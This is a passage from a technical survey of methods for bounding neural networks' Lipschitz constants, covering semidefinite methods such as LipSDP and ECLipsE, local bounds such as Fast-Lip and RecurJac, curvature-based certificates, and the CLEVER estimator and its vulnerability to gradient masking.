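This can fail because the two neurons may start at different places on the curve. In the example network, raising x from 0 to 1 raises both neurons' inputs by 1. The first neuron's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0, so the left side is 1 × (0 − 1) = −1.

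With a multiplier of 1 on the pair and 0 on each individual neuron, the quadratic expression for the example becomes −(v₁ − v₂)² − ρd². This is never positive for any ρ above 0, so LipSDP-Network would wrongly certify a bound such as 0.001 for a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, discovered the error using a very similar network. It has two tanh neurons and approximates cosine between −π/2 and π/2 to within 0.09. Its steepest slope is close to 1, yet the pair multiplier allows arbitrarily small bounds.

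LipSDP-Layer and LipSDP-Neuron remain valid because their multiplier matrices are diagonal. Each inequality therefore compares a neuron only with itself at two inputs, and the slope limits guarantee that it holds. The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still cites the original, uncorrected lemma for the set of allowed multipliers.

### The cost of depth and width

Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP on networks with one hidden layer. With one multiplier per neuron, the solver took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. With one multiplier per layer, it still took 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons, because the matrix is just as large.

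In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) estimate that the number of operations needed to solve the semidefinite program for a network with n hidden layers of m neurons grows like n⁴m⁴. The count is roughly proportional to the square of the matrix size times the square of the number of variables, and both are about nm. Doubling either the depth or the width multiplies the operation count by about 16.

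One remedy is to cut the network into pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP and multiply the results. Fazlyab and colleagues used five-layer pieces to bound a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. However, multiplying brings back the looseness of the product bound wherever two pieces meet.

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues avoided this loss in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Most blocks of LipSDP's matrix are zero because each layer interacts only with its neighbors, so they could replace the large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. They also added an adjustable parameter for tighter estimates, but Xu and Sivaranjani point out that, because of the error in LipSDP-Network, only a setting of zero is valid.

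### ECLipsE: one small problem per layer

Xu and Sivaranjani split the condition further, into a sequence of matrix conditions no larger than a single layer. In Syed and Hu's notation, the calculation starts with M₁ = I and computes, for each hidden layer k with weight matrix Wₖ,

Fₖ = WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ and Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖFₖΛₖ.

Here Λₖ is the diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers, which must be chosen so that Mₖ₊₁ has only positive eigenvalues. Computing F once more for the output layer and taking the square root of its spectral norm gives the certified bound. For any given multipliers, the split does not loosen the bound.

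Each M describes an ellipsoid. If the network's input changes by a distance of at most 1, the change v in the outputs of layer k satisfies vᵀMₖ₊₁v ≤ 1. The product bound passes only the radius of a ball from one layer to the next, while the ellipsoid also shows in which directions the outputs can change a lot. Different multipliers give different ellipsoids, all of which contain every possible change.

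LipSDP optimizes the multipliers of all layers together. ECLipsE chooses them one layer at a time, using a small semidefinite program to find the ellipsoid that the next weight matrix stretches least. Because each choice accounts for only the next layer, the bound can be slightly higher than LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast doesn't account for any later layers and sets Λₖ = I/‖Fₖ‖, which requires no semidefinite program.

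In the example network, the second layer maps the direction (1, 1) to zero and stretches the direction (1, −1) by √2, so only the extent in the direction (1, −1) matters.

- The product bound uses a circle whose radius is the first layer's spectral norm, √2, which gives √2 × √2 = 2.
- ECLipsE-Fast finds an ellipse that extends only 1 in the direction (1, −1), which gives √2, or about 1.41.
- ECLipsE can lengthen the ellipse along (1, 1) at no cost, because the next layer ignores that direction. In exchange, the extent along (1, −1) shrinks toward 1/√2, and the bound approaches the true value of 1.

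The cost of ECLipsE grows like nm⁴ and that of ECLipsE-Fast like nm³, so both are linear in depth. Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on a laptop, using ReLU networks with random weights and a time limit of 15 minutes:

| Method | 20 layers, 100 neurons each | 50 layers, 40 neurons each | 100 layers, 100 neurons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 0.346 | 260.8 | 95.3 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 0.310 (210 s) | 190.5 (216 s) | over 15 min |
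| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 (0.07 s) | 191.7 (0.04 s) | 74.6 (0.19 s) |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.276 (789 s) | 137.0 (499 s) | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE | 0.276 (36 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 57.7 (189 s) |

ECLipsE computes bounds within 0.3% of LipSDP-Neuron's wherever both finish, and ECLipsE-Fast computes bounds within 1% of LipSDP-Layer's, in a few thousandths of the time or less. Choosing the multipliers layer by layer therefore loosens the bound very little on these networks.

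The improvement over the product bound is smaller, less than a factor of 2 in all three columns. Every figure in the table is an upper bound, so the table does not show how far 57.7 is above the true constant of the 100-layer network.

The improvement grows with depth but shrinks with width. In random networks with 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's bound was 62% of the product bound with 20 neurons per layer, 85% with 100 and 91% with 1,000. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds on the widest of these networks, whereas ECLipsE did not finish within half an hour with 300 neurons per layer. A later version, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, computes bounds for small regions of inputs.

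A method called LipDiff also avoids the computationally demanding solver. It recasts LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem and optimizes it with gradients on graphics processors. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, LipDiff converged poorly on deep networks. For 50 layers, its bounds ranged from about 5 times to more than 2 million times the product bound.

### Better formulas and new uses

Syed and Hu noticed that ECLipsE-Fast's formula is one of many that satisfy the matrix condition. Multiplying the formula by any number c between 0 and 2 also gives a valid bound. In the example network, the bound becomes √(2/c), which is 1.41 for c = 1, 1.24 for c = 1.3, and close to 1 as c approaches 2.

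Another of their formulas replaces the spectral norm of Fₖ with the sum of the absolute values in each of its rows. This gives every neuron its own multiplier and is faster to compute. A third formula starts by subtracting a diagonal matrix from Fₖ/2. No formula is best for every network, but all give certified upper bounds, so Syed and Hu compute several and keep the smallest.

This lowered the bound from 18.79 to 17.32 for a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, and from 74.57 to 67.64 for a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons. The random network is apparently the one in the table above, since the starting value of 74.57 matches. Formulas have thus narrowed the gap to semidefinite programming, but ECLipsE's 57.7 is still considerably tighter.

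Two papers from September 2026 apply these bounds to systems in which a network's output influences its next input. In such a loop, even a moderately loose bound can make a proof fail. For example, a repeated calculation with a true Lipschitz constant of 0.9 brings any two starting points closer together in each round, but an upper bound of 1.1 is too loose to prove this.

In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) studied a neural network that predicts the voltages of an intact power grid. To predict the voltages after a line fails, they adjust the network's inputs to mimic the failure, but the adjustment depends on the voltages they want to predict. They therefore start from a guess and repeat the calculation, using each prediction to compute the next. They used semidefinite bounds to certify that this process converges for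 every single-line failure they tested on a standard 118-node grid model.

The other paper, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026), analyzes neural networks that control machines. A simple stability test uses only the network's Lipschitz bound. The paper's test includes the simple one as a special case and also accounts for some of the interaction between the network and the machine. A layer-by-layer decomposition reduces the network's part of the matrix condition to a size that depends on the widths of the last two layers and not on the depth.

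### Polynomial optimization for other norms

LipSDP measures changes in Euclidean distance, but robustness researchers often measure the largest change in any single pixel. Multiplying a Euclidean bound by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for an MNIST image, converts it to this other measure, but Wang, Prakriya and Jha consider the result too loose to be useful.

LiPopt, which Fabian Latorre, Paul Rolland and Volkan Cevher introduced in 2020, works with this norm directly. It treats the slope of each neuron as a variable between 0 and 1, so by the chain rule every entry of the Jacobian is a polynomial in these variables. With two hidden layers, each term is a product of three weights and two slopes. Bounding the Lipschitz constant then means bounding a polynomial over a box, for which general convex methods exist.

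Wang, Prakriya and Jha argue that polynomial optimization is too general for this problem. Their semidefinite program, GeoLIP, adapts LipSDP's inequalities to the pixel norm. On small networks it gave bounds 20% to 60% tighter than existing tools, and it also ran on deep networks that those tools could not handle. For one hidden layer, they proved that a semidefinite program overestimates the largest value over all on/off patterns by a factor of less than 1.783.

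### Building the matrix condition into the network

Semidefinite programming can also constrain a network during training. Pauli and colleagues alternated between ordinary training steps and a semidefinite program that pulled the weights toward values with a low LipSDP bound. This is slow. A more fundamental problem is that the set of weights satisfying a chosen bound is not convex, even though the condition is convex in ρ and the multipliers when the weights are fixed.

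ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, change variables so that the condition becomes convex in the transformed weights and the multipliers together. Their training method still has to solve a large semidefinite program repeatedly. They also consider splitting the condition into independent problems for each layer, but the solution of each such problem is simply the square of that layer's spectral norm. Multiplying these gives the product bound again, which shows that LipSDP's advantage comes entirely from coupling the layers.

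*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) removes the constraint. LipSDP's condition, with its signs reversed and a chosen bound γ filled in, requires a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Any matrix of the form PPᵀ has this property, so the method constructs P first and then derives the weights from PPᵀ.

The difficulty is that PPᵀ must have the right pattern, with zeros between layers that are not neighbors and a diagonal matrix of multipliers for each layer. Wang and Manchester achieve this with the Cayley transform, a formula that turns arbitrary numbers into matrices Aₖ and Bₖ satisfying AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I. Together with diagonal matrices Ψₖ of positive numbers, these give the weights

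Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁.

The bound γ enters through the Ψ matrices at the two ends of the network. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the underlying parameters without constraints, and the network satisfies the chosen bound at every step of training. Wang and Manchester also proved that, conversely, every network that meets LipSDP's condition for γ has weights of this form, so the method excludes no network that LipSDP could have certified.

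A more common way to guarantee a bound of 1 is to keep the spectral norm of each layer at or below 1. This excludes many networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1, including the example network, because no rescaling of its neurons brings its product bound below 2. The direct parameterization includes the example network because LipSDP certifies a bound of 1 for it. In Wang and Manchester's image classification experiments, networks built with the direct parameterization were more accurate against actual attacks than earlier Lipschitz-bounded designs, and they gave certified correct answers for a larger share of images.

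## How is a guaranteed bound computed for a small region of inputs?

LipSDP and its faster variants bound a network's Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, so they have to allow for every neuron being either on or off. In a small region around any given input, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout. Local methods identify these neurons first, so that only the remaining ones make the Jacobian uncertain.

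### Which neurons can switch

Suppose the region contains all inputs x within a Euclidean distance ε of a point x₀. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b receives w·x + b, which ranges from w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖ to w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖ over this region. A ReLU neuron is always on if the range is all positive, always off if it is all negative, and undecided if it contains zero.

In the example network f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), when the input is within a distance of 1 from x = 3, the first neuron receives between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3. Both are always on, so the slope is exactly 1 − 1 = 0. Within the same distance of x = 1.5, the first neuron is always on, but the second receives between −0.5 and 1.5, so it can be on or off. The slope then lies between 0 and 1.

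For later layers, the ranges have to pass through the activations. Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to do this, but it ignores that all neurons depend on the same input. For x between 2 and 4, one neuron in the example outputs between 2 and 4, and the other between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic puts their difference between −1 and 3, although it is always 1. Linear bounds avoid this error by writing the outputs as x and x − 1, whose difference is 1.

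An undecided neuron has no single linear formula. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, enclose it between two parallel lines. If the neuron's input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

u/(u − l) · y ≤ relu(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

These lines bound each later neuron's input between two linear functions of x, and a simple formula gives the minimum and maximum of each function over a ball. The resulting ranges are always valid, but they widen with depth because each layer's lines depend on the ranges of earlier layers. In a deep network, some neurons therefore count as undecided even though they never switch.

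### Fast-Lip

Weng and colleagues use these ranges in an algorithm called Fast-Lip, which bounds every entry of the Jacobian. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, the derivative with respect to input k is

Σᵢ vᵢ sᵢ wᵢₖ,

where wᵢₖ is the weight from input k to neuron i, sᵢ is the neuron's slope and vᵢ is its output weight. An always-on neuron contributes vᵢwᵢₖ and an always-off neuron contributes nothing. An undecided neuron may contribute either. The largest possible derivative therefore includes only the positive undecided terms, and the smallest includes only the negative ones. If the always-on neurons add up to 2 and the undecided terms are 3, −1 and −4, the derivative lies between −3 and 5.

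Fast-Lip finds this range for each input, keeps the larger absolute value and takes the norm of the resulting list, without searching through activation patterns. The resulting bound can be larger than the true maximum, because the worst case for one input may require a neuron to be on while the worst case for another requires the same neuron to be off. In deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats the calculation layer by layer, with ranges in place of the fixed weights vᵢ.

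### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival class. The rival can overtake only if g falls to zero. If L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of g within a distance R of x₀, then moving the input by a distance r ≤ R lowers g by at most Lr. So g stays positive as long as r < g(x₀)/L, and the certified radius against this rival is

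min(R, g(x₀)/L).

The smallest such value over all rivals is the certified radius for the input. R appears in the formula because L may not be valid outside the region. If L is instead a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores in the Euclidean norm, the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 · Lr, so the second term becomes the margin divided by (√2 · L).

Suppose the example network assigns an input to the positive class when f(x) is above 0.5. At x = 3 the output is 1, so the margin is 0.5, and the global constant of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.5. On [1, 5] the local constant is 0, so the output cannot change there, and the certified radius is 2, the distance from x = 3 to the edge of the region. The class changes at x = 0.5, so the true radius is 2.5.

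A larger region does not necessarily give a larger radius. On [0.5, 5.5] the local constant is 1, and the certified radius drops back to 0.5. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, solve this problem by combining regions of different sizes. If L(t) is the bound within a distance t of x₀, then moving by r changes g by at most

∫₀ʳ L(t) dt.

This holds because a point at distance t along the path lies in the ball of radius t, so the bound for that ball, L(t), applies there. In the example, L(t) is 0 up to t = 2 and 1 beyond it, so the integral is r − 2 for r above 2. It reaches the margin of 0.5 at r = 2.5, which is the exact distance to the boundary. For real networks, Zhang and colleagues approximate the integral from above with 30 steps.

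Weng and colleagues computed certified radii for networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small color photographs. The radii below limit the largest change in any pixel. They are averages over 100 images, each with a randomly chosen rival class:

| Network | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Smallest successful attack | Time for Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.00263 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 0.2 s |
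| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 3.1 s |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | below 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 78 s |

The true radius lies between the certified values and the size of the smallest successful attack. Fast-Lip certifies a much larger radius than the product bound does, but the radius it certifies shrinks quickly with depth, while the attack distance on MNIST hardly changes. On MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, where an exact calculation was possible, the true radius was 2.9 times Fast-Lip's with two layers and 4.8 times with three.

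Fast-Lin, a companion algorithm, uses the linear bounds on the scores directly, without computing a Lipschitz constant. It certified larger radii in all four rows. A Lipschitz constant limits the change between every pair of points in the region, which is more than a certificate for x₀ requires. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, Fast-Lip did better only for two-layer networks with distance measured as the sum of all pixel changes.

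With Euclidean distance, Fast-Lip can certify a smaller radius than the product of spectral norms does. On the four-layer MNIST network, it certified a radius of 0.065, compared with 0.177 from the product. Both certificates are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

Some gap between certified and true radii is unavoidable for fast algorithms. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n. Here n is the number of neurons, and a perturbation's size is the sum of the absolute changes it makes to the input's coordinates. For 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 9.

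### RecurJac

Fast-Lip's bounds get looser with depth because it treats entries of the Jacobian as independent even when they share an undecided neuron. Suppose the output's derivatives with respect to two first-layer neurons are both 1 + s, where s is the slope of an undecided neuron in the second layer. If both first-layer neurons are on and have input weights 1 and −1, the derivative with respect to the input is (1 + s) − (1 + s) = 0. Fast-Lip works backwards from the output and replaces each 1 + s by the range from 1 to 2, so it gives only the range from −1 to 1 for the derivative.

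RecurJac uses the fact that both entries are positive whatever the value of s. When an entry's sign is certain, the worst state of its neuron is also certain, because an undecided neuron maximizes a derivative by being on if its contribution is positive and off if it is negative. RecurJac fixes the neuron in that state and merges the weight matrices on either side of it, leaving a network with one fewer layer. In the example, the merged weights are 1 − 1 = 0, so the derivative is exactly 0. The algorithm applies this step recursively and uses plain ranges only for entries whose sign is uncertain.

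RecurJac also covers tanh, sigmoid and other activations whose slope is never negative. With these activations, each neuron has a range of possible slopes. For example, a tanh neuron whose input is between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42. RecurJac does not cover GELU or swish, because their slopes are negative for some inputs.

The recursion multiplies the amount of computation in Fast-Lip by at most the number of layers. On a ten-layer CIFAR network with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per bound on one processor core, and what is apparently Fast-Lip (called "FastLin" at this point in the paper) took 2.4 seconds. Versions that start from the input side took one to five hours, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs and the network has only ten outputs.

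For small regions, RecurJac's bounds were up to about a hundred times lower than Fast-Lip's. As the region grew, RecurJac's bounds leveled off at the value for the worst activation pattern, which is a global bound. This global bound was still orders of magnitude below the product bound.

The certified radii improved less. Against the most likely rival class, they were 25% larger than Fast-Lip's on a three-layer MNIST network and 31% larger on a four-layer one. The gain was 74% on a four-layer network trained on images altered by an attack (adversarial training).

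### Linear bounds on the chain rule

Shi and colleagues replaced the ranges for Jacobian entries with linear bounds. The chain rule multiplies weight matrices and activation slopes from the output back to the input. Shi and colleagues treated these multiplications as a second network, called the backward graph, attached to the first. The backward graph outputs the norm of the Clarke Jacobian, so a method for bounding a network's output can also bound the original network's local Lipschitz constant.

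The main difficulty is the product of a Jacobian entry J and the slope s of an undecided neuron, since both can vary. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and s between 0 and 1, the product also lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and RecurJac uses this range. However, the product can never be further from zero than J itself. Shi and colleagues therefore enclose it between two sloping lines,

½(J − 1.5) ≤ Js ≤ ½(J + 1.5).

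These lines are 1.5 apart, while the ends of RecurJac's range are 3 apart. The lines also keep J as a variable, so contributions from different neurons can still cancel in earlier layers. Shi and colleagues proved that no other linear bounds on this product are tighter.

They tested the method on image classifiers, measuring the largest change in any score relative to the largest change in any pixel. The figures are averages over 100 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs that are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's:

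| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4-layer convolutional | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
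| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The improvement over the product bound ranges from a factor of 5 in the first row to about 3,500 in the last. But a bound of 25,096 still certifies very little. The difference between two scores can change twice as fast as either score, so a margin of 10 would give a radius of 0.0002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, that is about a twentieth of one step.

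Exact methods cannot handle networks of this size, so it is unknown how far the bound of 25,096 exceeds the true constant. On a small network with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer, the exact method LipMIP found a constant of 12.13, and Shi and colleagues' method gave a bound of 12.28. With 64 neurons per layer, LipMIP did not finish in 1,000 seconds, while Shi and colleagues' method took 6 seconds.

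Bounds on individual Jacobian entries can prove that the output rises with a particular input throughout a region, which is true if the corresponding entry is positive there. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. They proved that the prediction rises with weekly working hours for 98% of the people tested and with age for 40%. RecurJac's looser bounds proved this for 95% and 32%, respectively.

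Zhang and colleagues had used the same idea to find regions where the gradient of a class score is never zero. In a two-layer network with leaky ReLU activations, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, such a region covered the entire input space. The region shrank steadily as they added layers.

### Splitting the region

Like LipBaB, Shi and colleagues' algorithm can tighten its bound by splitting the region at undecided neurons. It splits at the neurons where the gap between the two sloping lines contributes most to the bound.

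Splitting for about a minute per image lowered the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397. LipBaB, which uses interval arithmetic on each part, reached only 948 in about the same time. For the convolutional MNIST network, splitting lowered Shi and colleagues' bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. Settling k neurons can require up to 2ᵏ parts, so a minute of splitting probably did not settle most of that network's undecided neurons.

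### Narrower slope limits

Bounds on individual entries suit the pixel norm better than Euclidean distance, for which semidefinite methods are usually tighter. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, adapt their layer-by-layer method ECLipsE to a ball around an input. ECLipsE assumes that every slope lies between 0 and 1. The local version gives each neuron its own limits, which it works out as it moves through the network:

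1. The ellipsoid from the previous layer gives a Lipschitz constant for the input to each neuron. Its square is the neuron's entry on the diagonal of the matrix Fₖ = WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ, which ECLipsE already uses.
2. The neuron's input at the center of the ball, plus or minus this constant times the ball's radius, gives a range.
3. The smallest and largest slopes of the activation over that range become the neuron's slope limits.
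4. The matrix condition with these limits gives the ellipsoid for the next layer.

If the two limits are equal for every neuron in a layer, that layer is linear over the region and the algorithm merges it with the next one. If this happens in every layer, the whole network is linear there and the bound equals the norm of its Jacobian. In the example network, both neurons stay on within a radius of 1.5 around x = 3, so the local method returns a bound of 0.

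The method has three variants. The most accurate uses one multiplier per neuron, as ECLipsE does. The second uses one per layer, and the fastest uses a formula like ECLipsE-Fast's. Xu and Sivaranjani tried them on a random network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons. Its product bound was 31 billion, and the norm of the Jacobian at the center of the ball was 0.00154:

| Radius | One multiplier per neuron | One multiplier per layer | Formula |
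|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 million | 2.2 million | 21 million |
| 1 | 938,000 | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| 1/5 | 84,700 | 660,000 | 12 million |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 67,500 | 6.0 million |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2.7 million |
| 1/3125 | 0.00154 | 0.00154 | 601,000 |

At the smallest radius, the bounds from the first two variants match the norm of the Jacobian at the center. The true local constant cannot be smaller than that norm, so these bounds are exact to the precision shown.

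The most accurate bound falls by a factor of more than nine million as the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25. This is probably because undecided neurons widen the ranges of later neurons, leaving more of them undecided. The effect stops once the region is small enough for the neurons in the early layers to be decided. The formula is too loose to stop this effect at any radius in the table.

On a laptop, computing a bound for a network with 70 layers of 120 neurons took 24 minutes with one multiplier per neuron, 6 minutes with one per layer, and 3.4 seconds with the formula.

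A local bound can be higher than a global bound from a different method. On a random ReLU network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, the most accurate variant of the local method gave 35.0 for a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP gave 8.3 for the entire input space. The local method chooses its multipliers one layer at a time, which apparently loosened the bound here more than the narrower slope limits tightened it.

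The gains were also smaller on trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. For one image, shrinking the radius from 1/2 to 1/256 lowered the bound from 78.7 to 16.3, a factor of about 5. They trained a second network of the same size with a penalty on its Jacobian. On this network, the radii certified with the local bounds averaged 6.14 times those certified with the product bound.

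### Curvature bounds

A local Lipschitz bound has to cover the steepest point in the region, even if the function is much flatter at x₀. Another approach starts from the gradient at x₀, which automatic differentiation computes exactly, and bounds how fast that gradient can change. This bound is the curvature constant K, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient with respect to the input. K is the input-side counterpart of the smoothness constant. Both are generally infinite for ReLU networks, so this approach requires smooth activations such as tanh.

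Let G be the length of the gradient of g at x₀. Along a straight path from x₀, g falls at a rate of at most G at first, and this rate can increase by at most K per unit of distance. After a distance r, g is therefore at least

g(x₀) − Gr − ½Kr².

This stays positive up to the radius

r = (√(G² + 2K g(x₀)) − G) / K.

Suppose the margin is 1, G is 0.5 and the best available Lipschitz bound is 5. The Lipschitz bound then certifies a radius of 0.2. The curvature formula certifies a radius of 1 if K is 1 but 0.14 if K is 100, so it improves on the Lipschitz bound only when K is reasonably small.

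*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) also uses the gradient and the curvature bound to derive attack certificates, which guarantee that a class-changing input exists within some distance. A step of length r directly against the gradient reduces g to at most g(x₀) − Gr + ½Kr². With a margin of 1, G = 2 and K = 1, this bound reaches zero at r = 0.59, while the robustness formula gives 0.45. The nearest input where g reaches zero is therefore between 0.45 and 0.59 away from x₀.

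The same paper computes K layer by layer. The chain rule shows why this becomes difficult in deep networks. If f and g are now two successive parts of a network, with Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g and curvature constants K_f and K_g, the curvature constant of f(g(x)) is at most

K_f L_g² + L_f K_g.

For ten layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of 1, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1,024, but this rule gives a curvature bound of about 524,000.

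*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the same problem in practice. Deep networks trained without a penalty can have large curvature bounds and therefore small certificates, so the paper adds the curvature bound to the training loss. For networks trained this way, its certificates were significantly larger than those of CROWN, which bounds the scores directly with linear functions. Entesari and colleagues also propose their bound as a training penalty and tested their approach on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

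A curvature bound can sometimes yield the exact certified radius. Finding the nearest point on the boundary between two classes is normally a non-convex problem, so a search may stop at a point that is not the nearest. But the squared distance from x₀ is strongly convex, and adding a small enough multiple of a function with limited curvature keeps it convex. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* gives conditions, checkable for each input, under which the point found is provably the nearest, so its distance from x₀ is the largest radius that can be certified.

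## How sensitive are trained networks when measured?

A network's true Lipschitz constant is at least the largest Jacobian norm measured at any tested input, and at most any certified upper bound. Certified bounds are often very loose.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used such a bracket to study networks trained without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Their simplest test was a classifier with two inputs and 45 training points from three overlapping classes. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. The largest norm at a million points spread over the whole input square was 144.2, so the maximum at the training points was already 94% of that. They attribute this to the function changing fastest near the boundaries between classes, where training points tend to lie.

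A grid can't cover a space with thousands of dimensions, so they used other ways to look for steeper points in image classifiers. For ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, they took the 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms at these averages were higher than at ordinary photographs, but less than twice as high.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute at this scale. Each Jacobian has 1,000 × 150,528 entries, and computing one for all 1.2 million training images takes almost as much compute as training the network. Khromov and Singh therefore used random subsets for larger studies. For ResNet18, the maximum over a subset of 50,000 images was on average 21% below the maximum over the full training set, and with 200,000 images it was 11% below.

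### CLEVER

The largest sampled norm is usually smaller than the true maximum. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed CLEVER to estimate the difference. They wanted a robustness score that works for large networks and does not depend on any particular attack.

Let g again be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. CLEVER works as follows:

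1. It draws a batch of random points from a ball of radius R around the input x₀, computes the norm of g's gradient at each and keeps the largest.
2. It repeats this for many batches.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the batch maxima. That limit is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L.
4. It returns min(R, g(x₀)/L), the formula for a certified radius.

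The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory, which describes the maxima of large random samples. For example, if the gradient norms were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the maxima of batches of 200 would average 0.995. They would cluster just below 1, so the fitted limit would be close to 1.

Because L is an estimate, the resulting radius is not certified. If L is too low, the score overstates the network's robustness. Jordan and Dimakis compared estimates with exact values and found that the estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

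### Masked gradients

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case where CLEVER fails. In this case, a staircase function rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters the network. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every input. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and returns the highest possible score. But the rounding hardly changes what the network computes, so small perturbations can still fool it.

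A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not apply to it. Goodfellow removed this objection by replacing the jumps with steep ramps, which make the constant finite. If the ramps of a staircase with a single input take up a billionth of the input range, their slope is a billion, yet the chance that any of 20,000 random samples lands on a ramp is only about 1 in 50,000.

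Masking can also happen by accident. When a sigmoid neuron receives a very large input, its slope may be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell whether a high score reflects a robust network or gradients that were rounded to zero.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for designers, who know how their network processes its input. Designers can apply the rounding when they run the network but treat it as the identity function when they compute gradients. CLEVER also uses the scores before softmax, so a saturated softmax does not affect it.

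They tested this correction on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using 100 images and two transformations that hide gradients. One reduced each color channel to 3 bits, and the other applied JPEG compression. The figures are average Euclidean distances:

| Rival class | CLEVER, no transformation | CLEVER, 3-bit color | CLEVER, JPEG | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
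| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores instead of inflating them, so the correction works when the evaluator knows what is hiding the gradients. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case. The reply does not help with unnoticed numerical failures or with steep regions too small for random sampling to detect.

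The same paper adds a version of CLEVER based on curvature. It samples the norm of the Hessian and puts the estimated maximum into the curvature formula for a certified radius. On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR, its average score was slightly higher than the original's against the runner-up class (0.026 versus 0.024) but lower against a random class (0.036 versus 0.049).

### Choosing where to sample

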